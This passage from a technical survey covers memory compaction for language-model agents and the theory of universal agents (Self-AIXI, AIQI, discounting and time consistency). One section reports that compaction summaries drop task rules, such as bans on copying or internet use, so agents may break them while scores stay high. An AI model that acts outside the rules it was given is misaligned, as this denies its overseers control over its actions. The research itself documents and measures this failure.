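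In four of the five set-ups, both shorter records cut the cost by 40 to 60 per cent. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that beyond some point more context becomes a liability, but the solve rates support this only weakly. The shorter records' slight advantage in three set-ups is within the margin of error, and the only significant differences are in the last row, where the full transcript did better. The evidence on cost is much stronger, and it suggests that most old tool results don't help enough to justify the cost of keeping them.

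### When the model can't use what it has

The argument that more history never hurts assumes known probabilities and unlimited computation, and a language model has neither. *Slipstream* (2026) cites drops in accuracy of 13.9 to 85 per cent as the context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information, an effect researchers call context rot. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the accumulated context as "actively harmful" on long tasks, because outdated and mistaken text keeps influencing the model.

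A shorter record can be better than a complete one. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that compaction raised the share of problems solved in long SWE-bench Verified sessions by 12 percentage points without using more tokens. On questions about recorded sessions, a model with 1.2 billion parameters did better with the compacted record than with the full one, and a model with 9 billion parameters did better with compaction than with simple truncation. The gains depended on the context window being tight for the task, the session being long enough, and compaction starting early enough.

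Larger models seem less sensitive to the length of the record. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) started compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The tasks were reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. The starting point made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose windows hold a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on the research papers when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or later. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run.

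That looks like lost information, but scores on the research papers did not improve when Salle and colleagues saved the entire transcript to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. They stayed about the same for the two models with large windows and fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex. An agent may have no reason to search the file if it doesn't know what it has forgotten. These results are suggestive at best, because they come from only three papers, with two runs for each set-up.

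### What summaries lose

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from a single compaction. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then compressed the transcript to about a tenth of its length. The original agent continued from the same point with the summary, and could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

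On average the agents finished 56.7 per cent of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, the figure was 68.5 per cent. Some of the shortfall may come from the strict limit on actions, since a new attempt with the full transcript could also exceed it. The results also depended heavily on the kind of task, as these average success rates show:

| Point of compaction | Web search, with summary | Programming, with summary | Programming, with neither summary nor transcript |
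|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In web search, the evidence exists only in the transcript, so an agent that forgets the transcript loses more as the search goes on. In programming, the work is in the files, which serve as a memory outside the agent. An agent that had forgotten everything but kept the changed files solved 71.9 per cent of the programming tasks from the latest point. An agent that had to start again with the original files and the same number of actions solved 15.6 per cent.

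Chen and colleagues found that summaries cause failure in two ways. When a summary leaves out progress, the agent repeats work until it runs out of actions. When it presents a tentative finding as settled, the agent tends to stop too early. This distortion is arguably worse than an omission, because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

Rules are especially easy to lose. The instructions for the program-rebuilding task forbade copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary left out about one of these three rules on average, and about two were missing after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover a program's purpose from its files,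 but usually not an instruction to leave one of those files untouched. Success rates on standard tasks can therefore stay high while the agent forgets the rules it was given.

A structured store is an alternative to free-form summaries. *FactAgent*, the system in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), extracts facts from each search result, adds them to a list, and then replaces the result with the next one. The model sees only the question, the list and the latest result. With a model of 7 billion parameters, the system gave exactly the right answer to 51.2 per cent of questions on average over seven test sets, 3.2 points more than the best competing method. This gain can't be attributed to the store alone, because the system also uses a new training method that rewards useful facts. The paper offers a proof that the list preserves everything in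 the history that matters for the best policy. This can hold in practice only if the model extracts every relevant fact from each result before it is replaced.

Training can improve what a model keeps. *RECAP* (2026) trains the summaries and the agent's actions together, much as Kar and colleagues train a memory and a policy, and it faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. The only reward comes at the end of the task, and the effect of one summary depends on hundreds of later actions and perhaps on several more summaries. The reward is therefore a noisy measure of that summary's quality.

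### Measuring the loss

Defenders of complete histories can reply that all these methods need the history as a standard for judging agents. Even the distortion of Dong and colleagues and the benchmark of Kar and colleagues are defined on histories. The best policy for a given memory is too weak a standard on its own, because an agent with a useless memory can meet it. Without a standard based on histories, nobody can tell whether an agent does badly because the task is hard or because it forgot something.

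This reply is correct about measurement, but it doesn't show that the agent should store its history. A designer can also compare a memory with a larger one instead of a complete record. This comparison works if every increase in memory brings some benefit, but it fails in cases like Hutter's coin-toss environment, where remembering one observation seems useless until the agent remembers two.

Researchers could measure how much a summary loses by using tasks for which they can calculate the best policy over full histories. Suppose a language model plays Tiger and its summary reads "mostly left". If left is equally likely to lead by one or by two, opening the right door yields about 0.1 on average, because the expected gain of 6.7 with a lead of two almost cancels the expected loss of 6.5 with a lead of one. With the full transcript, the agent could tell when to open the door and when to listen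 again. The difference in expected reward between the best policy with the transcript and the best policy with the summary measures the effect of the lost information. If the summary reads "left leads by two" and the agent still listens again, the model failed to use information it had.

Nobody can calculate the best policy for a real programming or search task, so the design of Chen and colleagues would need a few more conditions there. Some agents would get the full transcript, some the summary, and some the summary with the missing passages restored. All would start from the same point and have the same number of actions. If restoring the passages raises success to at least the level reached with the full transcript, their absence caused the failures. Even then, the experiment would give only a lower limit on the loss, since a better model might get more out of the full transcript.

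## The case for predicting returns instead of searching the tree

An agent can keep its complete history and choose actions without searching the tree. For each available action, it predicts the total reward it will collect if it takes that action now and behaves as usual afterward. It then takes the action with the highest predicted total.

Like a greedy agent, an agent that predicts returns only compares a few numbers and picks the largest, but its numbers are long-run totals instead of next rewards. In the delivery task, a greedy robot compares 0.4 for delivering the small parcel with 0 for phoning the depot, so it never phones. A robot that predicts returns compares the total reward from each action over both cycles.

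Those totals depend on what the robot does afterwards. Suppose it faces the same task every morning and at first picks a gate at random, whatever the depot says. Phoning then brings 0.5 on average and delivering brings 0.9, so the robot delivers. But if it occasionally phones at random, it learns that after "north" the north gate brings 1 and the south gate 0. It starts driving to the gate the depot names, which raises the return from phoning to 1, so it switches to phoning. The expectimax search finds the same policy, but the robot needed many mornings and some random phone calls to reach it.

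Much of practical reinforcement learning works by predicting returns instead of searching the tree, usually in environments where states recur. Two theoretical agents, Self-AIXI and AIQI, extend this method to complete histories.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans from scratch in every cycle and discards the results. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues consider this wasteful in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero reuse their planning by training a neural network to predict the moves that their search selects. Self-AIXI takes this idea to an extreme.

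The agent uses AIXI's mixture over environments, ξ, and a second mixture, ζ, which is a weighted average of policies. These policies serve as hypotheses about the agent's own behaviour. After each action, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to that action, then rescales the weights. If "always phones" and "phones half the time" start with equal weights, three phone calls in a row raise the weight of the first to 8/9.

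The agent then calculates Q(h, a), the return it expects if it takes action a, the environment responds as ξ predicts, and the agent chooses later actions as ζ predicts. It maximises only once, by taking the action with the highest Q(h, a). At later moves in the tree, where AIXI would maximise again, Self-AIXI averages over the actions it expects to take. An exact calculation therefore still covers the whole tree of possible futures, even though Catt and colleagues describe the agent as learning instead of planning.

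By the agent's own estimates, the action it chooses is at least as good as the behaviour it predicts for itself, because a maximum is never below an average. The action then joins the history, ζ learns to predict it, and later estimates reflect the improvement.

Catt and colleagues prove that these improvements bring Self-AIXI to AIXI's level of performance. In every environment that ξ includes, the expected difference between the two agents' values, both calculated under ξ, goes to zero. The theorem assumes that ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy and that the agent is "sensible off-policy", a condition on what would happen after actions the agent does not take.

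### Sink or swim

The proof uses the gap between the best possible value after a history and the value that ζ predicts. The condition requires that, on average, the largest gap that any action leads to is less than 1/γ times the gap after the agent's own action. With γ = 0.9, the largest gap can be at most about 11 per cent larger.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion", and gives the example of an agent that is on one island and wants to reach a better one. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

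Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle. Jumping gives nothing in the first cycle, then 1 in every later cycle if the agent swims and 0 if it sinks. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 0.5 and jumping and swimming is worth 0.9. But if ζ gives swimming a probability of only 0.4, the agent estimates that jumping is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so it stays. It would certainly swim if it were in the water, because swimming gives 1 and sinking gives 0, but it never jumps, so its history contains only decisions to stay. The hypotheses "stays, but would swim" and "stays, but would sink" predict those decisions equally well, so their relative weights never change.

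The gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the island and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in the water, which is 50 per cent larger, so the condition fails. With these rewards, it fails whenever the predicted probability of swimming is below 5/9, which is also when the agent does not jump. Assuming the condition here therefore means assuming that the agent will jump, so the objection seems correct.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except for some exotic classes of environments. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) disprove this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps k ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. Self-AIXI is the case k = 1. For every k, they construct a computable environment and a universal prior with which the agent fails to converge to the best response to its own beliefs.

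Their counterexample uses the standard class of all computable hypotheses, but measures program length in a contrived programming language. The language makes the agent almost certain that it will press "up", even just after pressing "down" k times. Such a language is an unlikely choice, but the counterexample rules out a proof that covers all universal priors. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a related agent, whose planning depth grows without limit, does approach the best response.

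An agent's uncertainty about its own future actions can also be useful. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI assumes it will control its future actions, so it would keep returning to those rooms, planning to behave properly each time. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. Wyeth suspects an inherent trade-off between gaining this advantage and avoiding the swimmer's problem. In the same essay, he tries to derive near-optimality from an explicit assumption of self-trust, but a later note marks that theorem as broken.

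### How AIQI works

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts only its own returns. It has no mixture over environments or policies.

AIQI first simplifies the return by counting only the rewards of H cycles and rounding the result down to a multiple of 1/M. With M = 10, a return of 0.47 becomes 0.4. This leaves a finite number of possible values to predict.

Next, AIQI inserts past returns into the history, each directly after the action it followed. It can't do this in every cycle, because a return becomes known only after H cycles. If H is 3, the return from cycle 20 includes the reward from cycle 22, which the agent doesn't know yet when it acts in cycle 21. AIQI therefore inserts a return only every N cycles, where N is at least H. With N = 4, it chooses its action in cycle 21 using a version of the history with returns at cycles 17, 13, 9, 5 and 1, all of which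 it knows. In cycle 22 it uses a version with returns at cycles 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2. There are N versions in total, each with its own predictor.

Each predictor is a mixture of hypotheses about how the return depends on the history and the next action. When a return becomes known, the hypotheses that gave it a high probability gain weight. AIXI applies the same kind of induction to percepts.

For each available action, the predictor gives the probability of every possible return, and AIQI uses these probabilities to calculate the action's average return. With probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest average. With probability τ, it picks one of the available actions at random.

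### From one-step improvement to long-run optimality

Kim and Lee prove that for any margin ε, suitable settings make AIQI's value eventually stay within ε of the optimal value, with probability 1. This holds in every environment for which each predictor contains a hypothesis that gives the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. The settings H = 66, N = 104, M = 1,000 and τ = 0.001 satisfy their formulas when γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. The agent then has 104 predictors and picks an action at random once in a thousand cycles. AIXI has no such guarantee. AIQI's value under AIXI's mixture also eventually comes within ε of AIXI's value.

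The proof compares two gaps. The long-run gap G(h) = V⋆(h) − Vπ(h) is how far AIQI falls short of the optimal policy. The one-step gap g(h) is how much it could gain by taking the best action now and then behaving as usual:

g(h) = max over a of Qπ(h, a) − Vπ(h)

As the predictions become accurate, the one-step gap shrinks, because AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest predicted return. A small gap remains because of rounding, the limit of H cycles and the random actions.

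A small one-step gap at one history does not by itself make the long-run gap small. A better policy may require several changes at once, as in the delivery task, where phoning pays only if the robot also uses the answer. The two gaps are connected by this inequality:

G(h) ≤ g(h) + γ × (expected G after the next cycle)

To derive it, we write G(h) as the difference between the highest Q⋆(h, a) and the highest Qπ(h, a), plus g(h). The difference between the two maxima is at most the largest difference between Q⋆ and Qπ for any single action. That action brings the same next reward in both cases, so the two values differ only in later rewards, which γ discounts.

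The same inequality applies to the G on the right, and to the one after that. After L steps, this gives

G(h) ≤ g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … + γ^(L−1) g_(L−1) + γ^L

where g₁ is the expected one-step gap one cycle from now, g₂ the gap two cycles from now, and so on. The last term uses the fact that G is never more than 1. If γ is 0.9 and every one-step gap is at most 0.008, these gaps contribute at most 0.08. With L = 39, the last term is below 0.02, so the long-run gap is below 0.1.

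These expected gaps refer to hypothetical futures in which the agent takes the actions where it falls furthest short of the optimum. AIQI might almost never choose those actions, but its predictions must be accurate in those futures too. Random exploration ensures this by giving every sequence of n actions a probability of at least (τ / number of actions)ⁿ. If the predictions are accurate enough over the futures AIQI might produce, they can't be badly wrong in any of the hypothetical futures. In the island example, an agent that sometimes jumps at random would end up in the water and swim.

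This argument is enough to prove a limit theorem, but it gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes. With two actions and the settings above, the lower bound on the probability of a sequence of 39 actions is about 10^(−129), and the proof requires the prediction error to be about that small.

Kim and Lee apply nearly the same proof to Self-AIXI after adding random exploration. They show that its two mixtures together learn to predict the agent's real future, and that exploration makes the predictions accurate for hypothetical futures too. Self-AIXI's value then also eventually comes within ε of the optimum, where ε depends on the exploration rate. The proof no longer needs the "sensible off-policy" condition, but it still assumes that Self-AIXI's policy is among its own hypotheses.

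### Experiments against a planning agent

Both teams compared a computable version of their agent with MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI that averages over context trees. Catt and colleagues ran each agent once for 10,000 cycles on five small tasks. The table gives the average reward per cycle over the last 2,000.

| Task | MC-AIXI-CTW | Self-AIXI version |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
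| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The Self-AIXI version did better on the first three tasks, and Catt and colleagues found no significant difference on the other two. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because they come from a single run. In Tiger, for example, opening one more wrong door during the last 2,000 cycles lowers the average by about 0.055. The Tiger score of 0.5 is less than half of the roughly 1.08 that an agent earns by listening until one side leads by two reports.

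More importantly, both agents in this experiment plan, each by simulating 500 possible futures before every action. MC-AIXI-CTW picks its later actions in each simulation at random, while the other agent uses predictions of its own behaviour. The results therefore suggest that self-prediction makes a search more efficient, but the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can manage without searching.

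AIQI's experiments test this, because its computable version simulates no futures. Kim and Lee used rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight random seeds for each. AIQI outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW on all three tasks for a given amount of computing time. AIQI needs far less time per action, and Kim and Lee ran it for 100,000 cycles, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW. On the grid, they cut the planner's simulations to 40 per action to keep the running time manageable, and they note that the planner can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

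The comparison thus favours AIQI where experience is easy to gather and computation is limited, as in a simulated game. If every cycle involved a real delivery or a real patient, the number of cycles would matter more. The experiments also set N equal to H, which omits the extra cycles that the optimality proof requires.

### Learning from another policy's history

AIQI can fail when it learns from another policy's history. In Kim and Lee's example, a game consists of several button presses and gives a reward only at the end. Pressing button 1 every time gives a reward of 1. Starting with button 1 but pressing a different button later gives 0. Starting with any other button guarantees a small reward, such as 0.2.

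Suppose the other policy sometimes starts with button 1 but then completes the sequence only 10 per cent of the time. In that policy's history, starting with button 1 earns 0.1 on average and starting with another button earns 0.2. AIQI learns these averages correctly, but they describe what happens when the other policy makes the remaining presses. AIQI therefore avoids button 1, even though it could earn 1 by pressing it every time.

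An agent with a model of the environment can use the same history better. It learns from the few completed sequences that pressing button 1 throughout earns reward, and plans to do so. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to act optimally from another policy's history whenever some policy can do so for every environment in the class. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this property, even if a small loss is allowed. The difference matters for training agents on recordings of people or older systems.

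The damage need not be permanent if AIQI later takes control. Its own random exploration could have produced any finite sequence of actions with some small probability, so its optimality theorem still applies when its predecessor chose the first actions. AIQI can then learn that it completes the sequence more reliably than its predecessor, though this may take a very long time.

### The agent among its own hypotheses

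AIXI's mixture must contain the environment but need not contain AIXI itself. Self-AIXI and AIQI also need hypotheses that describe their own behaviour. Self-AIXI's own policy must be one of the policies in ζ. Each of AIQI's predictors must include the true probabilities of its returns, which depend on how AIQI will act. Researchers call this requirement a grain of truth, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993 for players in a repeated game who learn to predict one another.

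The requirement is hard to meet because it is circular. An agent's behaviour depends on its hypotheses, so adding that behaviour to the hypotheses can change it. Using all computable policies as hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the universal mixture over them is not computable. An agent that uses this mixture will therefore generally not be a computable policy, so its hypotheses won't include its own behaviour.

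Catt and colleagues did not give a suitable class of policies, which was Wyeth's other main criticism. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct one using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program itself consults the oracle.

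The oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when a probability is exactly at the threshold. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal chance, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which puts the probability at the threshold, where random answers are allowed.

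Wyeth and colleagues show that a version of Self-AIXI whose hypotheses are all the policies available to programs with such an oracle is itself one of those policies. Kim and Lee use the same solution for AIQI, which must then be allowed to break ties between actions at random. Ordinary programs can approximate some of these oracles ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close a particular approximation is. The assumption is therefore consistent, but ordinary programs still can't run either agent exactly.

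The agents in the experiments probably do not satisfy the requirement. Each context tree assumes fixed probabilities, but a learning agent's returns change as it improves. AIQI did well anyway, so a rough description of its own behaviour may be enough in small tasks.

### Whether planning is necessary

AIQI's theorem shows that an agent can become nearly optimal in the long run without explicit planning, even if no history ever recurs, provided that it explores and its hypotheses include its own behaviour. But AIQI has this advantage over AIXI because it explores, which a planning agent could also do.

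An agent that doesn't plan learns more slowly. A robot that plans, and knows that calling the depot always reveals the right gate, can decide to call on its first morning. In a longer task, where each step leads to reward only if all later steps are right, an agent that predicts returns may have to learn the last step first and work backwards, reaching each stage by chance.

An agent without an explicit search may still search implicitly. To predict a chess move's return accurately, it has to account for the opponent's replies and its own answers to them. A sufficiently broad class of predictors includes programs that do this by searching a tree. Catt and colleagues similarly note that a mixture over all computable policies can represent the evaluation and improvement of policies within itself. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that accurate prediction generally takes less computation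 than planning, although AIQI's experiments show large reductions in computation on small tasks.

Exploration and deeper planning both help an agent that is wrong about what it would do in situations it has never encountered. Exploration puts the agent in those situations, while planning works out the best action before it reaches them. MuZero combines learned predictions with a limited search, which seems a sensible compromise when experience and computation are both limited.

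## How far ahead the agent should look

Planning over the whole tree still requires someone to decide where the tree ends. The expectimax formula stops at cycle m, and nothing else in AIXI's definition determines m. Hutter considers the choice of m the only significant arbitrary one in the theory. The same choice arises for an agent that predicts returns, because its discount weights determine how much each future reward adds to the return.

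Any limit on how far ahead an agent looks is too short for some task. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, notes that a horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. However, an agent that looks as far ahead as possible can end up with no reward.

### Four ways to weight future rewards

A fixed lifetime gives every reward up to cycle m the same weight and later rewards no weight. A moving window always covers h cycles, starting with the present one, as in a chess program that searches to a fixed depth. Geometric discounting multiplies the weight by γ for each cycle of delay. A fourth scheme gives the reward in cycle k the weight 1/(k(k+1)), where k counts from the start of the agent's life.

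The last column of the table gives the effective horizon, here the number of cycles that carry half of the total weight.

| Scheme | Weight of the reward in cycle k, seen from cycle t | Effective horizon in cycle t |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | (m − t + 1)/2 |
| Moving window | 1 up to cycle t + h − 1, then 0 | h/2 |
| Geometric | γ^(k−t) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) |
| Growing with age | 1/(k(k+1)) | t |

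With γ = 0.95, the agent's effective horizon is about 14 cycles at any age. With a lifetime of 1,000 cycles, the horizon is 500 cycles at the start and 50 cycles in cycle 901. With age-based weights, the horizon is 10 cycles in cycle 10 and 1,000 cycles in cycle 1,000.

A fixed lifetime is the right choice if the designer knows when the agent will stop running. Hutter points out that designers seldom know this, since people run a machine longer if it works well. Geometric discounting suits an agent that survives each cycle with probability γ, but the designer has to pick γ, which fixes a time scale. Age-based weights avoid a fixed time scale, and Hutter finds them appealing because people aged k rarely plan more than about k years ahead.

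### A prize that grows while the agent waits

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows how badly a moving window can fail. An agent can take a prize only once. The prize is worth k/(k+1) in cycle k, so it is worth 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2 and 3/4 in cycle 3.

Suppose the window covers two cycles. In cycle 1, the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 in the next cycle, so it waits. In cycle 2, it can see the 3/4 in cycle 3, so it waits again. This repeats in every later cycle, and the agent never collects any reward.

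An agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles waits until the last cycle and gets m/(m+1). Under geometric discounting, waiting from cycle k to cycle k+1 multiplies the prize by (k+1)²/(k(k+2)) and its weight by γ. With γ = 0.9, the product of these factors is above 1 in cycles 1 and 2 and below 1 from cycle 3 on, so the agent takes 3/4 in cycle 3. An agent with age-based weights takes 1/2 in cycle 1, because its horizon is still short then.

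Lattimore and Hutter add that this kind of failure seems rare in game-playing programs, even though many search to a fixed depth. They suspect that few strategic games have rewards with this structure.

### Work without end

Removing the limit on how far ahead the agent looks causes a different failure. In an example by Hutter, an agent that works for s cycles in a row can then take s² cycles of holiday. Work brings no reward, and each cycle of holiday brings a reward of 1.

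With a lifetime of 110 cycles, the best plan is to work for 10 cycles and then take 100 off, for a total reward of 100. Alternating between two cycles of work and four of holiday would earn only 72. With a longer lifetime, the agent should work for longer before it stops. With an unlimited lifetime, it works forever and its total reward is 0, the worst possible result. Hutter's heading for this passage, "Immortal agents are lazy", is an odd fit because the agent never stops working.

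Unlike the agent with the moving window, this agent doesn't revise its plans. But it has no best plan, because whenever a plan has the agent stop working at some point, a better plan has it stop later. An agent that knows the rules would fail in the same way as AIXI.

Maximizing the average reward per cycle doesn't solve the problem either. Over an infinite life, the first million cycles have no effect on the average, so the agent can waste them without penalty. Discounting helps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best plan is to work for three cycles, take nine off and repeat.

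### Plans that the agent later abandons

An agent is time-consistent if the mere passage of time never makes it want to change its plan. People often aren't time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks, but prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years.

Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent can abandon its plan without having learned anything new. The simplest form of hyperbolic discounting gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay). Suppose an agent can take 10 in cycle 6 or wait and get 15 in cycle 7. In cycle 1, the delays are five and six cycles, so the 10 is worth 10/6 = 1.67 and the 15 is worth 15/7 = 2.14. The agent plans to wait. When cycle 6 arrives, the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 is worth 15/2 = 7.5, so the agent takes the 10.

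Under geometric discounting, the later reward is worth 1.5γ times the earlier one whenever the agent compares them, so its preference never changes. It waits if γ is above 2/3 and takes the earlier reward of 10 if γ is below 2/3.

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which weights are consistent. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that the agent gives in cycle k to the reward in cycle t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

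dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for all t ≥ k

If the condition holds, the values of all plans change by the same factor as time passes, so their ranking stays the same. If it fails, the relative weight of some pair of cycles changes, and an environment can offer rewards in those two cycles that make the agent switch its preference from one to the other. In the example, cycle 7 has 6/7 of the weight of cycle 6 when seen from cycle 1, but only 1/2 when seen from cycle 6. The agent switches because the ratio of the rewards, 10/15, lies between these two ratios.

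A fixed lifetime, geometric discounting and age-based weights all satisfy the condition. A moving window doesn't, because a cycle just beyond it has weight 0 now and weight 1 later, so the later weights can't be a multiple of the current ones.

If the weights on rewards depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice. The economist Robert Strotz showed this for continuous time in 1955. An agent with a growing horizon can therefore stay consistent only if it weights rewards by the cycle in which they arrive rather than by the delay.

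Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, express consistency as a rule for multiplying discount factors. Discounting from cycle 7 back to cycle 1 should give the same result as discounting from 7 to 6 and then from 6 to 1. The hyperbolic weights give 1/7 directly but 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 in two steps. Bellman's recursion discounts one step at a time, so it computes the wrong value with these weights.

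When the multiplication rule holds but the weights also depend on the date, the recursion still holds, though the best policy generally depends on the date as well as the state. Policies on complete histories already allow for this.

Small inconsistencies are fairly harmless. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, measured with the weights of cycle 1, is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from each cycle to the next. If an agent with γ = 0.9 looks only 50 cycles ahead, the loss is at most about 0.6 per cent of the largest possible total. The bound gives no such guarantee for the window in the prize example, because each new cycle enters that window with full weight.

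### Agents that know they will change their minds

An agent that knows its weights are inconsistent can plan for this. Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players, one for each cycle, who each choose a single action and judge the outcome by their own weights. Under an equilibrium policy, no player can gain by deviating alone, whatever the history.

Suppose the agent with hyperbolic weights can, in cycle 1, give up reward that it values at 0.3 at that time to make the 10 unavailable. A naive agent doesn't do this, because it expects to wait anyway. An agent that foresees its change of mind does, because 2.14 − 0.3 = 1.84 is more than the 1.67 it will otherwise get. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning.

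They prove that at least one equilibrium policy exists, and there may be several, provided there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the contribution of the distant future shrinks to zero. With a two-cycle window, the growing prize has exactly two equilibria. The agent takes the prize either in the first odd-numbered cycle, which gives 1/2, or in the first even-numbered one, which gives 2/3.

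In the first equilibrium, waiting in cycle 1 is pointless because the agent would wait again in cycle 2, and cycle 3 lies outside its window. Both policies are better than waiting forever, but the theory doesn't determine which one the agent should follow. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent weights.

The agent in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) keeps the weights it had at the start instead of restarting them in every cycle. In the example, it still values the two rewards at 1.67 and 2.14 when cycle 6 arrives, so it waits for the reward of 15. This makes hyperbolic weights consistent because the agent acts on its cycle 1 preferences in every later cycle. That is a reasonable choice for a machine with a fixed task, though it would be harder to justify for a person.

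### Experiments with discount functions

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested three kinds of discounting on AIXIjs, a web platform for demonstrating agents of this type. The agent knew its environment and planned by sampling possible futures. In each cycle, it could either collect a reward of 4 or take one of the six consecutive steps needed to reach a reward of 1,000. Over 200 cycles, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always working towards the large one earned 33,000.

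With geometric discounting, the agent took the small reward for γ up to 0.4 and pursued the large one for γ of 0.6 or more. At 0.5, it switched erratically between the two. With hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + κ × delay), it pursued the large reward when κ was below 1.8 and took the small one when κ was higher. At exactly 1.8, it planned in every cycle to take the small reward once more and then start on the large one, but it never did start.

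The agent with power discounting, which gives the reward in cycle k the weight k^(−1.01), took the small reward for about 100 cycles, then alternated between the small and large rewards, and finally pursued only the large one. It earned 15,412 in reward. Lamont and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting can cause procrastination and that the growing horizon made the agent more far-sighted with age.

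Lamont and colleagues' own numbers make both explanations doubtful. With κ = 1.8, an agent that starts immediately receives the 1,000 after five cycles, discounted to 100. An agent that takes the small reward first gets 4 + 1,000/11.8, or about 89, so an exact planner would start immediately. Under power discounting, the large reward is worth about 164 in cycle 1, while the small rewards over the same six cycles are worth about 10 in total, so an exact planner would again pursue the large reward immediately. The observed behaviour seems to come at least partly from the sampling search, whose settings they had to adjust for power discounting. The experiments therefore illustrate procrastination but are weak evidence about its cause.

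Moghimi and colleagues provide better evidence that consistency matters in practice. They trained two agents with hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games. One kept its initial weights, while the other restarted them at each step. The first agent, which was consistent, did better in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 40 per cent and a median of 18 per cent.

It also kept a considerable advantage over an inconsistent agent that was given the time, so access to a clock doesn't explain the result. However, each game had only three runs, and training lasted 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. The comparison also doesn't show whether hyperbolic discounting is better than geometric discounting.

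Ko and Huh's method does not use Bellman's recursion. It simulates many futures, calculates how a small change in the present state would affect the total reward, and uses the result to choose an action. On problems with hyperbolic and other non-geometric weights, it was more accurate and stable than methods based on the recursion. But it needs a differentiable simulator, and an agent in an unknown environment would first have to learn one.

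### Benefits and costs of a growing horizon

An agent that becomes more patient with age can avoid the incomplete learning that geometric discounting causes. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has a safe action with reward 0.95 never tries an unknown action that gives 1 or 0. If the reward in cycle k is instead weighted by 1/(k(k+1)), the best plan is to try the unknown action in cycle 36 or 37, which are equally good. By then, later rewards carry enough weight relative to the current one to justify the risk. Hutter reports that these weights lead to policies that learn to act optimally in bandit problems and in ergodic MDPs generally.

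The same weights make learning harder in broader classes of environments. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) look for a policy whose average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero in every deterministic computable environment. They show that such a policy exists with geometric discounting, though no computer can run it, and that none exists with the weights 1/(k(k+1)).

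Some environments may reward a long run of an action that looks inferior. To find out whether its environment is one of these, an agent of age t has to continue such a run for about another t cycles. If it keeps running these tests, it does noticeably worse than the best policy for a substantial share of its life, but if it stops, it misses the reward in environments that offer one.

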